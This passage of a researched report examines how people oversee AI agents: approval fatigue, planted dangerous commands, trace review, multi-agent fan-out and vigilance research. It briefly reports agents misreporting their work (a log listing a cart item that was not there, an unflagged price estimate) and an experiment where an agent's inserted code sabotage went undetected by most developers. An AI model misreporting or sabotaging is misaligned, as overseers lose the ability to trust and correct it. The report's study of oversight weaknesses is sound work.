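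People who approve an agent's actions describe both trust and fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees had a good reason to pay less attention, because the agent was working in a closed environment where it could do little damage. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

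The best evidence on missed errors comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before it changed Claude Code's default. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the experiment measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. The command was refused by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

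The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but the testers who had answered 50 prompts had probably also worked longer, and some may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Repetition during the session can't explain why most testers missed the command early on. They may have brought the habit from their normal work, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Even so, developers would have to be far more careful with their own code to come close to 89%.

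The approvers in the experiment would also have added little to auto mode's automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the approvers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still lets 11% through.

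Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues tested this with people supervising a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back, and then approved most of the actions that went beyond what they had requested. Their rules blocked fewer of those actions than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did.

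### Whether experienced users give up oversight

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

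Anthropic also looked at companies that build their own agents on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

Anthropic interprets the usage data as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Data from Anthropic's own staff offer some support for this. On their hardest tasks, Claude Code's success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. *The 2026 Singapore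 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets the usage data in the same way.

The same data could mean that people are giving up oversight. Manual approval makes the user pause before an action happens, while an interruption depends on the user watching at the right moment and may come too late. Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than correction. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

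Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to compensate with other safeguards. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Most of this gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

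Learning may not explain the whole trend. Anthropic tracked users who had signed up since late September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval unless users changed the setting. More experienced users may give it harder tasks that need more interruptions.

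The February data can't settle the question because they don't record missed errors. A user who interrupts in 9% of turns might be stopping nearly every serious mistake, or might be stopping none and interrupting because the agent is slow. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of new and experienced users and count how many each group catches. The August experiment included planted errors, but its participants were approving commands, not watching an agent they were free to interrupt.

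### Finding errors in the record of steps

Someone who lets an agent run may have to look for its mistakes in the trace afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when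 there were only two, and the participant believed it.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each design on different tasks and had only about 23 judgements of wrong answers per design, so the ranking is tentative. The reasons people gave for their judgements are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the sequence of steps, which can be sensible even when one of the steps is done badly.

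In the third study, 12 new participants used either the ordinary trace or one with the checklist built in. The checklist reduced the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it. But judging from the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

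The green ticks on the checklist may have encouraged this confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist repeated the mistake. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But participants missed nearly half of the errors even though they had several minutes for each task, could use the web freely and knew that some answers were wrong. An approver who sees the result between other jobs may well do worse.

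### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also involve the person by asking a question. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons Claude stopped.

| Reason Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
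| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Questions about the goal draw on what the approver knows more than most permission prompts do. The clerk may know much less about what a line of code will do than about whether the auditor wants figures for the calendar month or the financial period, which the agent may have no way to find out. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted an agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code.

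Asking helps only if the agent recognises when it should ask. Magentic-UI estimated the aquarium's youth price when it could have asked what to do. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and its figures don't show how often either happens.

AI companies try to influence this behaviour through documents that describe how their models should act. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, puts support for appropriate human oversight ahead of every other priority, including helpfulness. This includes not resisting when the right people tell Claude to stop an action. The document also treats excessive caution as a real drawback, so Claude shouldn't ask about everything. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, and pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.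 If Claude can't do a task as specified, it should report that instead of bypassing a safeguard.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly says that models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. For example, a user who asks for a tidy desktop probably doesn't want the model to delete every file on it. Models should take extra care before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, and say so when they can't carry out an instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world.

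These documents describe what the companies want, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave that way. An office that relies on an agent to ask before changing a supplier's bank details should test whether the agent asks, or set the product to require permission whatever the agent decides.

### What an approval is worth in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but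 EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and a prompt with approve and reject buttons would meet only some of its requirements. For example, a recruiter who can't tell how an AI produced a shortlist can reject it but has no sound basis for deciding whether to. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an approver needs to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions. The paper points out that governance rules seldom address whether people can realistically do this at every step.

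Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because such laws would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from this position, but its experiment with planted commands gives the position some support. Lawmakers could instead require evidence that people can notice problems and intervene in time.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of these algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The requirement can then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on that person instead of on those who chose or built the system.

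Human oversight can still help. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues stopped three quarters of unsafe requests with the best screen. Green proposes that the institution should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before it starts. The accounts office could test its clerk by planting forged payment requests among real ones. If the clerk caught only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the office would have a record of 400 approvals a month in the clerk's name but very little protection against fraud.

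## The orchestrator, who divides attention among many agents

A clerk who runs several agents at once must also decide which one to attend to next, whereas an approver can, in principle, give each request full attention. While the clerk answers the agent that reads invoices, the one that writes to suppliers may finish, get stuck or send the wrong letter. The number of agents the clerk can usefully run depends on how long each can work alone and how much of the clerk's time each needs when it stops.

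### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers faced this question long before office workers did. They call the number of robots that one person can keep usefully at work the **fan-out**. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, defines it as

fan-out = (N + I) / I = N/I + 1

N is the *neglect time*, how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. I is the *interaction time*, how long the person needs to deal with the robot.

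Suppose each of the clerk's agents works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. While one agent works, the clerk can attend to four others, so the fan-out is 5. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the clerk can finish only one other review in that time, and the fan-out is about 2.

Neglect time ends when an agent's work stops being useful, which may be long before the agent stops. If an agent works usefully for three minutes, then misreads which month to reconcile and carries on for another 17, its neglect time on that task is three minutes. Someone who judges how many agents they can handle by how long agents run between requests will therefore overestimate the number.

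Measured fan-outs vary a lot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task with simulated robots in which adding more began to help less at about eight. In a search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out was 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. The limit therefore depends on the task and the machine as well as the person. It may be lower for office work, because a wrong reconciliation looks much like a right one, whereas an operator can often see at a glance that a robot is in the wrong place.

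A clerk can also raise the fan-out by reading less. Suppose one piece of work in five contains an error, and that a five-minute look catches 40% of errors while a 15-minute review catches 80%. In an hour, the clerk can look quickly at 12 pieces or review four carefully. On average, the clerk passes 9.6 correct pieces and 1.44 with errors by looking quickly, and 3.2 correct pieces and 0.16 with errors by reviewing carefully. Looking quickly therefore adds five correct pieces for each additional error, so it is better only if an error does less harm than five correct pieces do good. That may be true of reminder letters to suppliers, but probably not of payments.

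### Queues and switching

The formula assumes that each agent needs attention exactly when the clerk becomes free. In practice, several agents may stop at once and then none for a while. The table shows what happens if the times vary at random but still average 20 minutes of work and five minutes of attention. It uses a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times.

| Agents | Requests answered per hour | Share of time the clerk is busy | Average wait before the clerk starts on a request |
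|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 38% | 1 minute |
| 5 | 9.6 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 11.6 | 97% | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 11.9 | 99% | 25 minutes |

With five agents, the formula implies that the clerk is always busy and no agent waits. In the queueing model, the clerk is idle a fifth of the time, yet the average request waits six minutes. Adding five more agents would produce only about two more answers an hour and quadruple the average wait.

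*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar warning about robots that learn to handle objects such as test tubes. It extrapolates from tests of a single robot to estimate that one operator looking after ten would be busy only 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. But those averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

Sharing a person among several robots can be worth some loss of performance, depending on how serious a failure would be. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person guided robots through cluttered scenes, either one at a time or four at once. Twenty scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time when done one at a time, compared with 25 minutes in groups of four. The robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often when they shared a person.

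Switching between agents also takes time. When the clerk returns to an agent after 20 minutes, they have to remember what they asked for, see what the agent has done since and work out what its question means. If that takes three minutes, each request needs eight minutes instead of five, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5.

In a 2008 study of drone operators, Cummings and Mitchell added these delays to the fan-out model. A drone might wait while the operator got their bearings or dealt with other drones, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed attention. In a simulation of one person controlling several identical drones, including the delays reduced the number of drones the model predicted that person could control by up to 67%. A reduction that large would take the clerk from five agents to fewer than two.

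Most of the delay came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator had to step in only for exceptions, lost awareness reduced the predicted number by 36%. Making agents more independent would shorten the queue, but the clerk could still fail to notice an agent that had stopped.

### What developers say about running several agents

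Programmers who run several coding agents describe the same problems. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft who do this regularly. Most had started because they didn't want to sit idle while one agent worked. They most commonly ran three agents at once, and all 14 said coordinating and monitoring their agents took real effort.

One participant "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" by the time they returned to an agent. Participants most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which can leave an agent stuck until someone responds. Another participant found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a program, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

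To avoid this, 11 of the 14 divided work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output, and seven kept written logs of what each agent had done. One participant sometimes gave small, independent tasks to 20 agents. That fits the fan-out model, since small tasks are quick to review and independent ones don't need reconciling.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, an automatic log and a dashboard that flags agents that need input. Sixteen other developers worked on one small project with the tool and another without it, spending up to 20 minutes on each. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25. Nearly all were still learning to run several agents, so people with established habits might gain less.

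The developers did not feel significantly more in control with the tool, or more successful at redirecting agents that needed redirecting. The study also left out code review and merging, which make up much of the work of checking. The tool made it easier to keep track of several agents, but the experiment can't show whether the developers could have checked three agents' work as well as one's.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

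*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has reorganised most of its work around agents. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to a newsletter article about the study, *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

The ratio doesn't mean that each employee was looking after six agents. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers added up the hours of sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts by itself. If an agent splits a job among five sub-agents for an hour, the total rises by at least five hours, although the employee may have only one conversation to follow. The researchers also assumed that every employee works 40 hours a week, so the true ratio is lower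 if staff work longer.

In sessions that employees directed, the agent spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The title, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of the job. The figure fits that complaint but doesn't show that people are overloaded. If an agent answers in one minute and the person takes four minutes to read the answer and write the next request, the agent waits 80% of the time even though the person has only one agent. A clerk with 20 of the agents in the queueing example would also leave them waiting 80% of the time. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what people were doing during the wait.

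The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer, lists the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*:

- Marketing and communications: 12 hours
- Legal, policy and trust: 26 hours
- Finance and accounting: 43 hours
- Engineering and research: 424 hours

The engineers and researchers don't have time to read everything their agents write. Each person's agents produce an estimated total of more than six million words a week. At 250 words a minute, reading it all would take more than 400 hours, and a week has only 168.

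Employees have responded with what the study calls *meta-work*, which includes writing instructions for agents, planning jobs for groups of them and building screens to monitor them. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of employees' sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. An automated classifier estimated these shares from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it may have miscategorized some sessions. Because sessions vary in length, meta-work doesn't necessarily take up 22% of employees' time.

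Some of this work should save attention later. Dominguez reports that Anthropic's collection of standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. If an instruction stops ten agents from asking the same question every day, it soon saves more than the hour spent writing it. But someone has to keep 8,500 instructions up to date and notice when two of them conflict.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to growth and to hiring for non-technical roles, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. People may be spending the time they save on coding to decide what to build. Those decisions also need attention, and reviewing agents' work faster wouldn't speed them up.

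### How many agents most people run

Anthropic's staff are probably unusual. They build the agents, and one of them told the researchers about the "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, studied a much wider group in *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*. It analysed 30 days of data from Claude Code users at many companies. Even at their busiest moment of the month, 84% of these users ran only one or two agents. Another 11.4% reached three, and 4.7% reached four or more. Only 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent.

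Jellyfish suggests that people reach an "attention barrier" at about two agents, though it acknowledges that its data can't confirm this. Many people may have had little use for a second agent. Among those who never ran more than one, the median user was active for 0.7 hours in the month, compared with 32.5 hours for those who ran four or more. The data are therefore better evidence of how common it is to run several agents than of how many a practised person can manage.

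Even the heaviest users spent more than 80% of their active time with a single agent. They may have been switching between agents, reading one agent's work while the others waited. But the data don't include sub-agents or agents from other companies, so some users were probably running more agents than Jellyfish could detect.

People who can manage several agents at once may still find it tiring. For a 2026 article in Harvard Business Review, Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who did little. Workers rated themselves more productive with two AI tools than with one, and slightly more productive still with three, but less productive with four or more.

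The survey asked people once and relied on their own ratings. Demanding jobs may both require more oversight and tire people out, and three AI tools are not the same as three agents. An experiment can rule out the effect of the job by keeping it the same and changing the number of machines. *From One to Many* (2024) did this with small robots. People found the task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly when they worked with them for longer. This makes it more plausible that the number of agents itself helps tire people.

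### Agents that can't show what is urgent

A long queue does less harm if the person can deal with the most urgent request first, but agents are poor at showing which one that is. An Anthropic engineer in the study, whom Hochstein quotes, compared them to small children, one of whom announces "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" with as much concern as another who is bleeding from a cut finger.

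Suppose five agents in the accounts office are waiting for the clerk, and each needs five minutes of the clerk's time. Four have questions about date formats. The fifth has found a payment to the wrong account, which the clerk can cancel only in the next ten minutes. If the clerk answers in order and that request came last, the clerk will reach it after 20 minutes, too late to cancel the payment. The clerk could skim all five requests first, but at a minute each that takes half of the ten minutes, and new requests may arrive in the meantime.

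According to Hochstein, agents can't judge when to interrupt because they don't have a good model of what the engineer is trying to do or is busy with. Designers of automation have known about this problem for over 20 years. Hochstein cites a paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues, which argued that a machine needs such a model to work well in a team with people. Even with complete information about its own task, the agent with the question about dates can't determine that it should wait unless it also has information about the payment.

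Some Anthropic employees have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests. An agent that sees the whole queue could put the payment first. But if it wrongly ranks the payment last, the clerk may be less likely to notice than if they had skimmed the queue themselves.

### The argument that attention is the bottleneck

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. The strict version of this argument has three premises:

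1. Agents produce more than the people directing them can read.
2. A person must check all of it.
3. Checking doesn't get any faster.

If all three are true, useful output can't grow faster than the hours people spend checking. Adding agents would only make the queue longer, which is nearly what happens between eight and ten agents in the table above.

Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. An agent that writes without pausing therefore produces text six to nine times as fast as a person can read it. By the fan-out formula, someone who read every word could keep only about 1.1 agents at work.

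But the number of words an agent writes is a poor measure of how much anyone needs to read. An agent may write thousands of words of notes and commands to change ten lines of code. People can also ask for less. One developer in the interviews had agents write short summaries because the full logs were overwhelming. And in some departments, people could read every word. Anthropic's marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours a week to read everything their agents write.

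Whether a person must check all of it depends on the work. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed already relied on agents' notes and didn't look at the code. Dominguez reports that engineers at Anthropic removed or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and directory. If agents' code is no worse than people's, there is less reason to read every line, especially since programmers have never checked all of each other's work that closely.

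That comparison has limits, because engineers remove only the faults they find. The number of commits (sets of changes saved to a shared program) per engineer also rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. If engineers revert the same share of commits as before, each now has about five times as many bad ones to deal with. Some faults are also much worse than others. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code, mostly because they had barely reviewed the code.

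*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), contrasts software, where programs can test much of the output, with law, where a qualified person has to assess it. A company could therefore let agents move 1,000 files to a new format without anyone checking each one, as long as a reliable test shows that nothing else has changed. It would be much less wise to let agents write 1,000 contracts without anyone checking each one.

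Whether more capable agents will help depends on whether checking gets faster. Suppose a new model lets the clerk's agents work for 40 minutes instead of 20. If they produce twice as much, and the clerk needs ten minutes to review it instead of five, the fan-out is still 5. Longer unattended runs raise the fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than the work. Faster agents make the problem worse because they reach the next review sooner. In GDPval, where experts took far longer to review GPT-5's work than the model took to produce it, the fan-out would be only 1.04.

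Making a single decision cover many cases can slow the growth in review time, however. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out that an operator who gives several robots the same command spends less time on each. The clerk could decide once how to treat a supplier's new delivery charge, instead of answering the same question for 30 invoices. Automatic review may also take over part of the checking. Neither helps much when every case is different and needs an expert's judgement. The ParallelPilot experiment shows that a tool can help people keep up with more agents without making them feel any better able to correct those agents.

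So the argument is strongest for long, varied work that is hard to test and in which mistakes matter, and weak for work that a program can check or that can safely go unread. Anthropic's figures combine both kinds of work, so they can't show how much a shortage of human attention limits the company's output.

### Whether idle agents matter

Even if agents spend most of their time waiting for people, the wait may do little harm. Hochstein points out that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. A company pays a full salary to an employee who sits idle for 80% of the day, but it pays mostly for the work an agent does, because a waiting agent uses very little computing power.

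Waiting matters when it delays something people need. If an agent has a question about an invoice due today, every hour in the queue brings the company closer to a late fee, but the same hour does no harm if the invoice is due next month. The Anthropic study measures how long agents wait, but a company would need to know which waits held up other work.

It would also need to know whether the extra output was worth having. Dominguez trusts the rise in commits less than any other figure in the study, and a commit can be anything from a corrected spelling to a new product. An experiment could test whether attention is the bottleneck by giving some teams more of it, for example by cancelling half of their meetings, and checking whether they finish more of the work that matters. The study observed how people already worked, so it can't answer that question.

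Outside Anthropic, the bigger gains may come from changing what people pay attention to. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. These companies are Anthropic's customers, and the interviews don't measure the gains. But a company that reorganises its work can drop some checks, or give them to people who have time for them.

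In the accounts office, that might mean running fewer agents. Suppose the clerk has an hour for reviewing agents' work. A batch of supplier letters takes 10 minutes to review and saves 15 minutes of writing, while a reconciliation takes 15 minutes to review and saves an hour of manual work. In that hour, the clerk could review six batches of letters, saving 90 minutes of work, or four reconciliations, saving 240. As long as there are reconciliations to do, the clerk should leave the letter-writing agent idle, even if that looks wasteful to a manager who looks only at agent activity.

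## The exception manager, who handles what the AI passes on

An exception manager leaves the agents alone until they flag a problem, so one person can cover far more work than an orchestrator, who can check on any agent that seems to need attention. The job often combines two similar-sounding duties: answering escalations, when the system stops and hands over a case, and watching a system that seems to be working, in case it fails without detecting the failure.

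A clerk who answers an escalation knows which invoice may have a problem. The clerk may still make the wrong decision, or the agent may never escalate the invoices that matter. A clerk who watches payments go through has to spot an unflagged problem among hundreds of payments that are fine. People are bad at this even when they are skilled and trying hard.

### Watching for long periods

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols watched radar screens for the faint blips of German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, the crews missed more and more blips as a watch went on, despite their training and obvious motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported the occasional double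 step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

Psychologists call this fall in detection the **vigilance decrement**, and have found it in a wide range of tasks. It usually levels off within 20 to 35 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth reduced or eliminated the decrement by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect. A company that has a clerk watching payments would do better to schedule breaks than to remind the clerk to concentrate.

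Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become less willing to report a signal they aren't sure about. Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. People may also stop looking for a while, which would reduce both correct reports and false alarms. The remedy depends on the cause, because a clerk who has become reluctant to report doubtful payments needs different help from one who has stopped looking.

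### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even with unlimited time for each case. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

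Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

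The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference. But they also knew that no patient depended on their answers, which should have made them less careful. A fairer test would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice at once if half their real patients had cancer.

Signal detection theory separates two explanations for such misses. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell a target from a non-target, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they want before reporting one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

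d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of non-targets reported)

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy scans in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, which gives a d′ of 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic. If only their criterion had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have fallen to about 10%. They may therefore have become both more reluctant to report a cancer and worse at seeing one, though 100 scans are too few to be sure.

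The wider evidence suggests that people are more reluctant to report targets when they are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target (g = −1.80), but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

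Evans and colleagues point out that it is often sensible to demand more evidence for something rare. Someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer, for example, is probably wrong. But this habit does harm when missing a real case is much worse than a false alarm, as with cancer or a payment to a thief.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. This seems to contradict Mackworth, who found that feedback helped. The content of the feedback may explain the difference. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment with mammograms in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. A clerk who sees only that payments went through correctly gets the kind of feedback that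 encourages misses.

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, but could correct many of their misses if given the chance. An "undo" button would help a clerk who clicks too quickly, but not one who never saw the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

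Most of this research used images, and invoices may be different because a clerk can compare an invoice with an order, while a radiologist often has to interpret an ambiguous shadow. Still, sending the exceptions to a clerk makes errors rare among the payments that go through unattended, so the clerk has good reason to expect no errors in those payments.

### Taking over without knowing what has happened

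Someone who notices a failure must then deal with it. This takes **situation awareness**, the engineering term for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. People build this up as they control a process, but may not if they only watch. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task that an expert system could perform. When the system failed, people with less situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People who kept partial control lost less situation awareness.

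Later results are less clear. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports "somewhat mixed results" from the few studies that systematically varied the degree of automation. A medium level of automation therefore does not reliably keep people ready to take over.

Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants in 1983. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this and must act on very little information. The accounts clerk would be in the same position if an agent stopped halfway through a payment run, perhaps with an hour left before the bank's deadline. The clerk would need to know which suppliers the agent had paid, which it had written to and what it had assumed about a disputed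 delivery. Mitchell and colleagues cite a similar finding that software developers become "cognitively distant" from agent-written code and find even simple problems hard to fix.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones. People lose the easy work that kept them informed and in practice. One of the remaining tasks is monitoring the system, which Bainbridge thought impossible to do well. A company installs an automatic system because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions as they happen. At most, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable.

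The obvious solutions tend to move the problem elsewhere. An alarm can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A manager can make operators write down readings every hour, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, an invoice agent might guess a missing order number each month, and the clerk would learn of the problem only when a guess sends money to the wrong supplier. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

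Automation that performs well is even harder to watch over. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people used a simplified flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected most faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The computer's reliability stayed at either 56% or 88% for some participants and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. Participants whose computer varied in reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer stayed constant caught far fewer.

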